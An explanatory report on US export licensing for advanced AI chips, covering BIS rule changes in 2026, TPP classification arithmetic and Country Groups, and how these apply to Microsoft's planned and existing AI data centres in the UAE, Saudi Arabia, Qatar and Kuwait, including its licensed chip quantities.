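# US chip export licensing and Microsoft's Gulf AI data centres

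## Microsoft's Gulf plan and the rules it depends on

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to much of the world, mainly to keep them away from China's military and the Chinese firms that could supply it. Installing such chips in the Gulf requires a US licence unless a provision in the rules makes one unnecessary. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. It changed them several times in 2026, and two of the changes, in July and November, directly affect data centres in the Gulf. Between those two changes, on 23 September, Microsoft said it would spend more than $10 billion in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait by 2030, partly on AI data centres.

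An AI chip is a processor that performs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, which is most of the computation involved in training an AI model and answering its users' requests. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games, and the US company Nvidia is the main seller. Microsoft buys thousands of these chips, installs them in data centres and rents out their computing power through Azure, its cloud business.

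Microsoft divides Azure into cloud regions, which are groups of data centres in one area where customers can store data and run software close to home. Many regions contain several availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and networking, so that a fire or a power cut at one need not stop the others. Email, storage and databases run on ordinary processors that the AI chip rules do not cover, so a new region may open with many restricted chips, a few or none, even if the company advertises it as "AI powered".

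### The announcement

Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave the figures to Reuters in an interview carried in Geo News' *Microsoft plans over $10bn Gulf investment with focus on resilience* (2026). He said the money reflects both building infrastructure and expanding Microsoft's operations in the region. TradeArabia's *Microsoft commits over $10bn to Middle East AI, cloud expansion* (2026) specifies that the total covers capital and operating expenditure. Microsoft also plans to spend more than $400 million on subsea and overland cables across the Middle East by 2030. It is unclear whether the $10 billion includes that sum.

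Microsoft unveiled the plan at the UN General Assembly, and The National's *Microsoft announces technology framework with UAE, Kuwait, Qatar and Saudi Arabia* (2026) described it as a framework with the four countries. Smith said the company could not break the total down by country or project, partly for security reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much of the sum will buy AI hardware, or how that hardware will be divided between the UAE, where the July 2026 rule lets approved parties receive AI chips without a licence, and the other three countries.

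Kelsey Warner of the news site Semafor calls the sum "a drop in the bucket" next to global AI spending, but also a vote of confidence in the region (Warner (2026), in *Microsoft doubles down on investment in the Gulf*). Microsoft will carry out some of the plan with national AI companies. In 2024 it paid $1.5 billion for a minority stake in Abu Dhabi's G42, and Smith sits on G42's board. Microsoft is also working with Saudi Arabia's Humain and Qatar's Qai "in selected areas", in Smith's words, but does not plan to invest in either.

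### What Microsoft already has in the four countries

Microsoft's Gulf business is largest in the UAE. It opened its first cloud regions there in 2019, and losclouds' *Cloud Regions*, a directory of cloud sites, lists two, UAE North and UAE Central. In a November 2025 post, Microsoft put its spending in the country at just over $7.3 billion from 2023 to the end of 2025. More than $4.6 billion went on AI and cloud data centres, $1.5 billion on its stake in G42 and the rest on running costs. Microsoft has also disclosed US licences for Nvidia GPUs in the UAE, and says it uses those GPUs to offer its own models and those of OpenAI, Anthropic and open-source developers.

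Qatar has a working region too. Microsoft lists its opening among the headlines on its data-centre site, and OnMSFT's *Microsoft added Qatar to its list of live datacenter regions* reported the launch in 2022, after an original target of 2021. In October 2026, Meeza, a Qatari IT services company, announced that it would offer Microsoft's "sovereign private cloud" from its own data centres, according to Telecompaper's *Meeza partners with Microsoft to launch sovereign private cloud service in Qatar*. The service uses Azure Local, a version of Azure that runs on equipment at a customer's or partner's site. Meeza runs the data centres in this arrangement, which can matter a good deal when BIS considers who is receiving the equipment.

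Saudi Arabia should have a working Microsoft cloud region by now, but it is uncertain whether it does. Microsoft (2024) reported in December 2024 that construction was complete on three sites. In February 2026 Microsoft (2026) told customers they could use the region, Saudi Arabia East, from the fourth quarter, and on 31 August Microsoft (2026) narrowed the date to November. The region is in the Eastern Province and has three availability zones. On 28 November Dante (2026), writing for the software firm Ifynx in *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟*, found it still marked "coming soon" on Microsoft's public list of regions. Dante adds that such pages often change only on the day a region opens, so the label is weak evidence of a delay. But a moderator on Microsoft's own question forum had written in August that the fourth quarter was a target and not a confirmed date.

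The August release promises customers only "supported" cloud and AI services for "eligible" workloads, and it names no AI chip or export licence. Zainab Al-Amin, a Microsoft executive, told the Saudi newspaper الاقتصادية (2026) that Microsoft will supply its services to Humain and offer Humain's language model, Allam, on Microsoft's platforms. Neither arrangement shows whether the three Saudi sites will house restricted chips.

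Kuwait is furthest behind. Microsoft and the Kuwaiti government announced a partnership in March 2025, which Oladimeji (2025), in *Microsoft to Develop Azure Cloud Region in Kuwait*, reported would produce an "AI powered" Azure region. Kuwait Times' *Kuwait partners with Microsoft to drive AI and digital transformation* says the terms include plans for an AI data centre. In its own headline, Microsoft announced only an "intent" to establish the region. A year later, Omar Al-Omar, the minister of state for communication affairs, still called it "upcoming" in an interview with Canales (2026) for Oxford Business Group, and noted that Google's cloud in Kuwait was already operating. Microsoft opened an innovation centre in Kuwait on 15 November 2026, with the prime minister present, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait PM attends opening of Microsoft's digital innovation center* (2026), but does not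 appear to have launched the cloud region since.

### How much of the money is new

Nearly eleven months before the Gulf plan, Microsoft made a pledge for the UAE alone, which Semafor's *Microsoft expands in UAE with $15.2B in investment* (2025) reported on 3 November 2025. The $15.2 billion total covered 2023 to 2029, so it included money Microsoft had already spent. For the start of 2026 to the end of 2029, Microsoft promised more than $7.9 billion, made up of more than $5.5 billion in capital spending on AI and cloud infrastructure and almost $2.4 billion in local operating expenses and cost of goods sold.

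The $2.1 billion difference between $10 billion and $7.9 billion is not a reliable measure of either the new money or the combined share of Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait.

The UAE pledge and the Gulf plan cover different periods. The UAE pledge started in January 2026, so Microsoft had presumably spent part of it by 23 September, when spending starts to count towards the Gulf plan. The UAE pledge stops at the end of 2029, while the Gulf plan runs to 2030, perhaps to the end of that year. If Microsoft spends the $7.9 billion UAE pledge at an even pace, a little under $2 billion a year, about $6.5 billion of it would fall between the September announcement and the end of 2029. That would leave $3.5 billion of the Gulf plan's $10 billion for everything else. If the UAE spending continued at the same pace through 2030, it would take up about $8.4 billion and leave $1.6 billion, less than half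 as much. An even pace is a doubtful assumption, since data-centre spending is usually uneven.

Both totals are also minimums. "More than $10 billion" could mean $10.1 billion or $12 billion, and "more than $7.9 billion" is equally imprecise, so the true gap could be larger or smaller than the gap between the stated figures. It is unclear whether the two totals count the same costs. The UAE figure expressly includes the cost of goods sold, while the public descriptions of the Gulf figure mention only capital and operating expenditure.

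Smith told Reuters that Microsoft was keeping all the investments it had planned before the war and was "in fact adding to them". If so, the UAE budget may have grown since November 2025, and some of the new money may be going to the country that already had the most. A large part of the $10 billion was probably already in Microsoft's UAE plans. Smith gave no figure for the additions, and the size of the increase is not public.

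### The war and the data centres

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and was still going on when Microsoft announced its plan. Data centres were attacked during the war, including Amazon Web Services (AWS) facilities in Bahrain and the UAE. AWS is Amazon's cloud business and the main rival to Microsoft's Azure. Geo News reported that by late September the UAE had seen few attacks since May, but several other Gulf countries still faced threats.

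Amazon has since said that it is pressing ahead in Saudi Arabia and that its first region there is on schedule to open in December 2026, according to Dante. It announced the region in March 2024, with a planned investment of more than $5.3 billion. Because the region is a new site, its schedule does not show how far Amazon's facilities in Bahrain and the UAE have recovered.

The attacks explain why Microsoft talks so much about "digital resilience", meaning keeping services running and critical data safe when something fails. Availability zones protect customers well against an accident at one site, but less well against an enemy who can strike several sites in the same province or cut the power or cables they all share. Customers usually address this by keeping a copy in another region, but governments and banks often want their data to stay inside the country, and Saudi Arabia is getting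 only one Azure region. Microsoft lists no paired region for it, so there is no designated partner to which Azure would copy data.

Cables are the other weak point. In September 2025, before the war, breaks in several cables under the Red Sea slowed Azure traffic between Asia and Europe, and Microsoft had to send it by longer routes. The $400 million is for overland lines and extra subsea lines, which give traffic alternative routes. Smith said Microsoft had been doing resilience assessments for local partners since the first week of the war.

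### The vocabulary of export control

If Microsoft decided a site in Abu Dhabi had become too dangerous and wanted to move its GPUs to Doha, it might need permission from BIS, even though it owned the chips and they were already outside the United States.

The reason lies in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting civilian, dual-use and some military goods. ("Dual-use" goods have both civilian and military uses, and AI chips are a clear example.) The EAR continue to apply to a controlled item after it has left the country. They also cover many chips that factories in Taiwan make, because the design or the manufacture relies on US technology. Three sorts of movement count:

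- An export is a shipment out of the United States, such as a server that goes from Texas to Dubai.
- A re-export is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as the move from Abu Dhabi to Doha.
- An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country, as when one company in Riyadh sells its servers to another.

Renting out a chip's computing power doesn't fit neatly into any of these, because the chip doesn't move. BIS's remote-access rule, in force since 19 November 2026, covers that case. It places restrictions on renting overseas computing power to companies headquartered in China and other arms-embargoed countries.

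The chips at issue are advanced computing items under the EAR, a category that covers AI chips above certain performance limits and servers containing them. Where the EAR require permission to move one, a company can use an export licence or a licence exception. An export licence is BIS's permission for a specified shipment or set of shipments. The company applies and explains who will receive the goods and what for, other US departments may review the application, and approval usually comes with conditions. A licence exception is a standing permission in the EAR, which is much faster to use because the company does not have to apply. The company, rather than BIS, decides whether the shipment meets the exception's conditions. It must keep records, and if it ships after misreading the conditions, it has broken the law.

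Which of these a company needs depends partly on where the goods are going. The EAR sort countries into Country Groups, lists that BIS uses in many different rules. Group A:5 contains the most favoured countries, including Britain, Germany and Japan. Group D:4 contains countries that raise concerns about missile technology, and D:5 contains those under a US arms embargo, including China. A country can appear on several lists. Because BIS reuses these groups, which long predate controls on AI chips, a list about missile technology came to affect data centres in the Gulf.

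### How the controls reached the Gulf

BIS first restricted exports of advanced AI chips in October 2022, targeting China. The Gulf states could still buy them freely. American officials soon worried that Chinese buyers would get the chips through other countries or subsidiaries abroad. In August 2023, Nvidia told investors that the US government now required licences to sell its leading chips, the A100 and H100, to some customers in the Middle East.

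In October 2023 BIS wrote the wider control into the EAR, extending the licence requirement to countries in Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5 unless they also belonged to A:5 or A:6. The UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait were all in D:4 and in neither A:5 nor A:6, so from 17 November 2023 companies needed a licence to send them advanced computing items. BIS could still grant licences, and Microsoft says it was one of the few companies to secure them for the UAE under the Biden administration.

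In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced AI chips almost everywhere and then relaxed the requirement according to a country's tier. The United States and 18 allies and partners were in the top tier and faced few limits, while arms-embargoed countries were in the bottom tier and had almost no access. All other countries, including the four in Microsoft's plan, were in the middle tier, and the rule capped the total computing power that companies could ship to each of them through 2027. The standard cap was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the EAR's measure of a chip's computing power, or roughly 50,000 H100 chips.

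Large American cloud companies could avoid the country caps by earning a special status from BIS. A company with that status had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and could place no more than 7 per cent of it in any one middle-tier country. For a company of Microsoft's size, 7 per cent is a large number of chips, so its UAE business could have kept growing. Smith still objected, arguing in a February 2025 blog post that second-tier treatment would drive friendly countries towards Chinese suppliers. Supporters of the rule wanted the caps in order to keep the largest AI clusters in the United States and close allied countries, and to make it harder for chips to leak to China.

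Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the caps, but on 13 May, the day President Trump arrived in Riyadh at the start of a Gulf tour, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and intended to rescind it. Other licensing requirements for the Gulf remained, and Microsoft still needed permission for its next GPUs in the UAE, which it got that September. BIS did not remove the rule's worldwide licensing system from the EAR until November 2026, so for eighteen months exporters had to read the regulations alongside a press release to know which parts BIS would enforce.

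## Working out whether a chip shipment needs a licence

An exporter tests a shipment in this order:

1. Classify the item under the EAR.
2. Find the destination's Country Group.
3. Identify the companies that will receive and use the item, and where each has its headquarters.
4. Check what those companies will use it for.
5. If the destination, a company or the use triggers a licence requirement, look for a licence exception that covers the shipment.

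A shipment can need a licence because of its destination, the companies involved or the intended use alone, so an exporter who finds no problem with the country still has to check the customer.

The exporter should first check whether the EAR apply to the item, which they nearly always do for AI chips. In January 2025 BIS extended the regulations to chips in the main AI class made anywhere in the world, if they have a sufficient link to US technology, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility* (2026). BIS kept that worldwide reach when it removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

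### Classifying the chip

The EAR sort controlled goods by Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a short code for each type of product. AI chips above certain performance limits belong in ECCN 3A090, with the more powerful ones in 3A090.a and the less powerful ones in 3A090.b. Computers and circuit boards containing such chips belong in 4A090. Some servers have a different ECCN because of another feature, such as encryption, but the same control still applies to them. Their codes include ".z", and eCFR's *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, which contains the licence requirement, lists them beside 3A090 and 4A090.

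An exporter works out a chip's TPP with this formula:

**TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length**

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can perform each second, in trillions. In a multiply-accumulate operation, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. Manufacturers count that as two operations in their data sheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. The exporter can therefore multiply the published figure in teraflops (trillions of operations a second) by the bit length, which is the number of bits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied.

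Most AI chips can work in several number formats. Shorter formats are less precise but faster, and the exporter must use whichever gives the highest TPP. The exporter must also use the performance figures without sparsity, a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Nvidia often gives more prominence to the figures with sparsity, which are twice as high for the A100 and H100.

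BIS set the current limits in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). A chip falls in 3A090.a if either:

- its TPP is at least 4,800; or
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92.

A chip that misses both of those tests falls in 3A090.b if either:

- its TPP is at least 2,400 and its performance density is at least 1.6; or
- its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 3.2.

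Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres, counting only the parts made with modern, non-planar transistors. Without a limit on performance density, a designer could stay under the TPP limit by making smaller chips and selling customers more of them. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are outside both tiers if the manufacturer neither designs nor markets them for data centres.

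The table applies the formula to three Nvidia products, using the company's published figures without sparsity. The GB300 combines a CPU with Blackwell Ultra GPUs, and its figures are for one GPU.

| GPU | 16-bit formats | 8-bit formats | 4-bit formats | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 1,248 × 4 = 4,992 | 4,992 |
| H100 (SXM version) | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | None published | 15,832 |
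| GPU in a GB300 | 2,500 × 16 = 40,000 | 5,000 × 8 = 40,000 | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 60,000 |

All three chips are in 3A090.a. The A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, exceeds the 4,800 limit by only 4 per cent, but it also meets the density criterion, because its area of 826 square millimetres gives a density of about 6.04. A chip's age does not exempt it from control, so a company selling old A100 servers still has to apply the test.

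The choice of format doesn't affect the TPP of the A100 or H100, because their speed doubles each time the bit length halves. But the GB300's GPU is three times as fast in the 4-bit format, FP4, as in the 8-bit one, so FP4 gives the controlling value. An exporter who used the 8-bit figure would still conclude that the GPU is in 3A090.a, but would understate its TPP by a third. The mistake matters more when converting a shipment into A100-equivalents, because each of these GPUs counts as about twelve A100s by TPP, and the 8-bit figure gives only eight.

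BIS's own statements offer a rough check on the arithmetic. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a January rule about exports to China, gives Nvidia's H200 as an example of a chip with a TPP below 21,000. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same peak computing speed, so its TPP should also be 15,832. The TPP of the GB300's GPU is nearly three times the rule's 21,000 threshold.

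Exporters also sometimes add up TPP across many chips. As of August 2026, the regulations required licence applicants to total the TPP of every chip in each item, according to CustomsMobile, which republishes them. A GB300 rack with 72 GPUs has a total TPP of 4.32 million. This total doesn't affect classification. A server belongs in 4A090 if any single chip inside it meets the limits, and having many weaker chips does not make it a controlled item.

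### The destination's Country Group

Under the basic rule, which BIS introduced in October 2023, a company needs a licence to send advanced computing items to a country in D:1, D:4 or D:5, unless the country is also in A:5 or A:6. Israel, for example, is in both D:4 and A:6, so the destination alone does not trigger the requirement.

Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait get no such help. BIS's current list, *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740*, puts all three in D:4 and D:3, the latter of which covers concerns about chemical and biological weapons. None is in Group A. All three are in Group B, which makes some licence exceptions available for other goods but doesn't lift the chip requirement. When BIS removed the worldwide requirement in November 2026, it restored the one for D:1, D:4 and D:5, so chip shipments to these three countries remain subject to it despite the rescission of the AI Diffusion Rule.

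The UAE is where an exporter can most easily go wrong, because it is an exception to the basic rule. BIS moved it from D:3 and D:4 to A:5, the most favoured group, in July 2026, but kept the licence requirement for chips, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Under the basic rule, chips could have gone to any company in the UAE without a licence. Instead, a shipment is exempt only if the company receiving the chips and every end user are UAE government agencies or companies that BIS has approved for chips by name. State-owned companies do not count as government agencies. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, identifies advanced computing as the area where the policy announcement and the legal text differ most.

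For companies that BIS has not approved, a rule change in November left some doubt about whether the more powerful 3A090.a chips still need a licence for the UAE. In July BIS named the UAE in the licence requirement for 3A090.b chips. For 3A090.a chips it relied on the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement, which was still in the EAR and which BIS announced it would keep enforcing for the UAE. It rescinded that worldwide requirement in November. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the notice that made the change, presents the new country restrictions as "in addition to the current license requirements", so BIS presumably meant to keep the UAE requirement for both tiers. An exporter with an unapproved customer in Dubai should still check the amended § 742.6 rather than rely on the July wording. Microsoft would need no licence either way, since BIS has approved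 it.

### The companies receiving and using the chips

The EAR distinguish several parties to a shipment. The ultimate consignee is the company abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is the company abroad that receives and ultimately uses them. At a data centre that Microsoft owns and runs, Microsoft is normally both. If Meeza in Qatar took delivery of restricted servers for its own data centres, Meeza would be the ultimate consignee even though the software on the servers came from Microsoft. A purchaser or a freight company may also appear in the paperwork, but in the UAE, BIS requires approval only for the ultimate consignee and the end users.

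Then the exporter has to find out where each company and its ultimate parent are headquartered. If either is headquartered in Macau, China or another D:5 country, the shipment needs a licence wherever the data centre is. For example, a shipment to the London office of a Chinese cloud company needs a licence, although Britain is in A:5. BIS first imposed this requirement in November 2023 and restated it in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May.

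BIS also keeps lists of companies and people that face extra restrictions. The best known is the Entity List. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to companies that listed parties own, and two months later it suspended that change for a year. The suspension was due to end on 9 November 2026 unless BIS renewed it, according to BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025). An exporter should confirm whether the wider restrictions are in force before clearing a customer that has a company on one of these lists as a shareholder. Approval in the UAE doesn't override any of these restrictions.

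### What the chips are for

Some uses require a licence even when the country and the companies involved do not. One such control, in D:4 countries, covers items intended for missiles and drones that can travel at least 300 kilometres or whose range is unknown. That part of the missile and drone control stopped applying to the UAE when it left D:4, but it still applies to Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait. An ordinary cloud region is unlikely to trigger it, but a contract with a Gulf defence ministry might.

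Since November 2026, the remote-access rule has also required a licence if the exporter knows the chips will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Each GPU in a GB300 has 60,000 TPP, so 200 of them, or less than three full racks, reach that limit. The rule applies worldwide, so Microsoft has to consider it in the UAE.

"Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness that something is highly probable. BIS can infer knowledge from a company's decision to ignore obvious signs, so not asking the customer is a poor defence.

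### Licence exceptions

An exporter whose shipment requires a licence may still be able to use a licence exception, but the EAR rule out most of them for advanced computing items, including the chips in a large AI data centre. In April 2024, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* added an exception called Advanced Computing Authorized to the paragraph that sets those limits. It does not cover chips that are both in 3A090.a and designed or marketed for data centres, which excludes the A100, the H100 and the GB300's GPU.

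The same paragraph refers to an exception for servicing and replacement parts. Subject to its conditions, this exception might let Microsoft replace a failed board in a server it had exported lawfully, but Microsoft could not use it to equip a new building. In November 2026 BIS kept another exception, Advanced Compute Manufacturing, which serves companies that develop, produce or store chips, not cloud companies that buy them to run in data centres.

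The July rule made a licence exception called Strategic Trade Authorization available to Microsoft in the UAE. Microsoft can use it there for controlled equipment other than chips, such as thermal imaging cameras for site security. It does not need the exception for chips because the licence requirement for them no longer applies to approved parties.

### Whether a US headquarters helps

A US headquarters does not exempt Microsoft from the licence requirement in Saudi Arabia, Qatar or Kuwait. The November rule has an exclusion for companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, but BIS wrote it for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the countries it was adding to the licence requirement. The exclusion also applies only if whoever ships or transfers the chips does the required reporting.

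BIS added the five countries because it thinks they "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Yet Microsoft can send GB300 servers to its own data centre in Malaysia without a licence, as long as the reports are filed and the use is permitted, while it needs a licence to send them to its own data centre in Qatar. This is probably because the Gulf states had been under the licence requirement since 2023, whereas BIS was imposing a new one on the five countries and chose to spare American companies.

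In the UAE, Microsoft gets licensing relief because BIS has approved it by name. BIS put it in a category of AI companies headquartered in the US, but that category had only eight members in July. A US cloud company that isn't on the list must still ask BIS for approval or apply for a licence.

### Four shipments compared

Suppose Microsoft sends GB300 servers to each of the four countries, for data centres that it runs itself. It will not resell the servers, no restricted party is involved, and it will not supply customers headquartered in China above the limit. Three of the shipments start in Texas, and the one to Qatar starts at a Microsoft site in Abu Dhabi.

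| Route | Type of movement | Destination's Country Groups | Is a licence needed in December 2026? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas to the UAE | Export | A:5 and B | No | Microsoft is an approved party and the only end user |
| Texas to Saudi Arabia | Export | B, D:3 and D:4 | Yes | D:4 triggers the requirement and no exception fits |
| Abu Dhabi to Qatar | Re-export | B, D:3 and D:4 | Yes | The same requirement applies to re-exports |
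| Texas to Kuwait | Export | B, D:3 and D:4 | Yes | D:4 triggers the requirement and no exception fits |

"Yes" means Microsoft must have a licence before the servers move. BIS may already have granted one. If Microsoft has to apply, BIS decides after reviewing the case. The UAE result would change if the servers went to an unapproved local partner, even one under contract to a UAE ministry. Servers containing only ordinary processors and storage are not advanced computing items, so the chip requirement would not apply to them in any of the four countries. Other parts of the EAR still might.

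### Moves and changes after delivery

The shipment to Qatar shows how a company can break the rules with chips that reached the Gulf lawfully. Under the EAR, trucking chips from Abu Dhabi to Doha is a re-export to a D:4 country, and Microsoft's approval covers only chips going to or within the UAE. A logistics manager might reasonably see the trip as a regional delivery, because the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar and Kuwait belong to a customs union.

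Microsoft could move servers in the other direction, from Doha to Abu Dhabi, without triggering a new licence requirement, because the July rule treats re-exports to approved parties the same way as exports. It would still have to check the licence that allowed the chips into Qatar, since its conditions might restrict where they go next.

Because moving GPUs out of the UAE requires a licence, Microsoft could not count on removing them from a threatened site at short notice. It would do better to have spare chips already licensed and installed elsewhere, and to shift customers' work to them.

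A change of user can require a licence even if the servers stay where they are. If Microsoft sold its old A100s in Dubai to a nearby private hospital, that would be an in-country transfer to an unapproved end user and would need a licence. Selling its servers in Riyadh to Humain would also need one, unless an existing licence covered the sale. The original paperwork named Microsoft as the user, and BIS has not approved anyone else.

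The November rule extends the same principle to computing power. If a data centre starts supplying Chinese-headquartered companies with computing power above the 12 million TPP limit after its chips have arrived, the operator or owner may need a licence. Morrison Foerster points out that this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original shipment. A customer can also move into the restricted group if a Chinese company buys it, and a cloud operator that checks ownership only when it opens an account will miss the change.

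## Microsoft's licences for the UAE and the computing power they cover

Before BIS exempted approved parties in July 2026, Microsoft needed export licences for the AI chips it sent to its UAE data centres. It obtained them from two administrations and disclosed the quantities in its November 2025 post on UAE spending. Microsoft gave the figures in A100-equivalents, a unit that expresses a mixed stock of chips as the number of Nvidia A100s with the same computing power:

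- Licences from the Biden administration let Microsoft build up 21,500 A100-equivalents in the country, using A100, H100 and H200 chips.
- Licences that the Trump administration approved in September 2025 allow it to ship another 60,400, in the form of GB300s.

The total of 81,900 A100-equivalents combines chips that had already arrived with chips that Microsoft had permission to send. BIS doesn't publish individual licences, so outsiders cannot check either figure against an official record. Microsoft also didn't disclose how many licences it holds, when they expire or which data centres they name.

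The 21,500 figure also measures computing power in A100 equivalents, not the number of chips. An H100 or H200 has about 3.2 times the TPP of an A100, so Microsoft could have reached 21,500 with about 6,800 of the newer chips or with 21,500 A100s. Microsoft used all three models, so the actual number of chips is between those two totals.

### From the May 2025 agreement to the September licences

During President Trump's Gulf tour in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership framework. The two presidents also attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which G42 would build with American partners, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

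According to Middle East Eye's *Microsoft receives licence to export thousands of AI chips to UAE*, the original agreement envisaged exports of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025. Of these, 400,000 would go to data centres and projects managed by American companies, and 100,000 would go directly to G42. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report.

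The 2025 agreement did not change the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), so exporters still needed licences. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) calls the agreement preliminary. By July 2026 the Commerce Department was referring to a "finalized" framework.

Microsoft got its licences about four months after the presidents' meeting, and says it was the first company to receive any for the UAE under Trump. Brad Smith said in an interview for Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025) that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had issued no licences after the May visit and that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE. G42 was still waiting for its licences at that point.

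The cause of the delay is unclear. Middle East Eye notes that some US officials were reluctant to give Gulf states unrestricted access to American technology because of those states' ties to China, but that would explain slow approval for G42 better than for Microsoft. Microsoft hasn't disclosed when it applied, so its wait may have been shorter or longer than four months. In remarks carried by The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*, Smith thanked Lutnick for championing the licences and did not blame him for the delay.

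Smith's account of the shortage is plausible, but outsiders can't measure how large the shortage is. He was speaking for a company that wanted more licences, and he gave no figure for how much of its UAE capacity was in use. Microsoft cites its own estimate that 59.4 per cent of people in the UAE use generative AI, the highest share in the world. That is evidence of strong demand for AI, but not necessarily for chips in the country, because data centres in Europe can also serve users in the UAE. A local shortage would most affect customers who must keep their data in the country, such as government agencies.

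### Converting 60,400 A100-equivalents into GB300s

Microsoft's post gives no method for converting GB300s into A100-equivalents. Two reasonable methods are to compare the chips by TPP, the measure BIS uses, or by their throughput in 16-bit formats, which developers have long used to train AI models.

The table below uses speeds without sparsity, from Nvidia for the A100 and from *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, for the GB300's GPU. The GPU's 4-bit speed of 15,000 teraflops agrees with the 1,080 petaflops that Nvidia lists for a rack of 72. SemiAnalysis puts each GPU's power needs at 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of the host processor, networking and cooling.

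| Step | By TPP | By 16-bit throughput |
|---|---|---|
| One A100 | 4,992 | 312 teraflops |
| One GB300 GPU | 60,000 | 2,500 teraflops |
| A100-equivalents per GB300 GPU | 12.02 | 8.01 |
| GPUs in 60,400 A100-equivalents | About 5,025 | About 7,540 |
| Racks of 72 GPUs | About 70 | About 105 |
| Power at 2.12 kW per GPU | About 10.7 MW | About 16 MW |

The 16-bit method gives 50 per cent more GPUs because it leaves out the GB300's extra speed in 4-bit, which TPP includes. Both methods give the same earlier figure of 21,500, because the A100, H100 and H200 have no such jump in speed.

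Microsoft more likely based its figure on total processing performance (TPP) than on 16-bit throughput. Licence applicants must report TPP, so Microsoft would have had the number and could have divided it by the A100's 4,992. But the Export Administration Regulations don't use "A100-equivalent" as a unit, and a company describing its capacity to customers might well have used 16-bit throughput.

Rack sizes do not show how many GPUs the licences cover, because 70 full racks measured by TPP and 105 full racks measured by 16-bit throughput both come to 60,577 A100-equivalents, which is close to Microsoft's figure. The safest reading is that the September licences cover between 5,000 and 7,500 GPUs.

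Two other ways of comparing the chips would not be a sensible basis for a licence quantity. The first is speed in INT8, an 8-bit format for whole numbers. Nvidia lists 24 petaops for a whole GB300 rack, or about 333 trillion operations a second for each GPU. The older A100 performs 624 trillion, which makes it nearly twice as fast by this measure, although nobody would buy a GB300 for INT8 work. The second is Nvidia's advertised figure of up to 50 times the output of its Hopper systems, the generation that includes the H100. That figure combines faster responses for each user with more output per megawatt, and it depends on the model and software as well as the chip.

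The term "GB300" can also be misleading because Nvidia uses it for a module that combines one CPU with two GPUs. The same shipment would contain only about 2,500 to 3,800 of these modules.

### Published estimates of the chip numbers

Several news reports omitted the word "equivalent". Fortune (2025) ran an Associated Press report that the licences let Microsoft ship "more than 60,000 Nvidia chips", including GB300s. A shipment of 60,400 GB300 GPUs would fill about 840 racks and need roughly 128 megawatts, between eight and twelve times what the licences cover. Middle East Eye similarly wrote of "tens of thousands" of advanced chips, although its headline correctly says "thousands" and the article later gives the correct A100 figure.

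Semafor reported that the new chips would nearly triple Microsoft's computing power in the UAE. The 60,400 is 2.8 times the earlier 21,500, but Microsoft keeps the earlier chips, so the total would rise to 3.8 times its previous level. "Nearly quadruple" is the better description. Techzine's *Microsoft expands AI cloud with billions in Gulf region* repeated that description from the news site SiliconANGLE, but gave the new total as 81,900 H100s instead of A100s. The total is equivalent to about 25,800 H100s, so the article overstated Microsoft's capacity by a factor of more than three.

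The errors matter because the debate over export controls is about how much computing power the United States is letting leave the country. Someone who took Fortune's number for GB300s would conclude that Microsoft had used about 12 per cent of the 500,000 chips a year in the May agreement, when the correct share is between 1 and 1.5 per cent.

### Comparison with Stargate UAE and a large American site

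Stargate UAE, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster, is the first phase of the Abu Dhabi campus. It is named after Stargate, a joint venture of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to build AI infrastructure. G42, which leads the project, is controlled by Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president.

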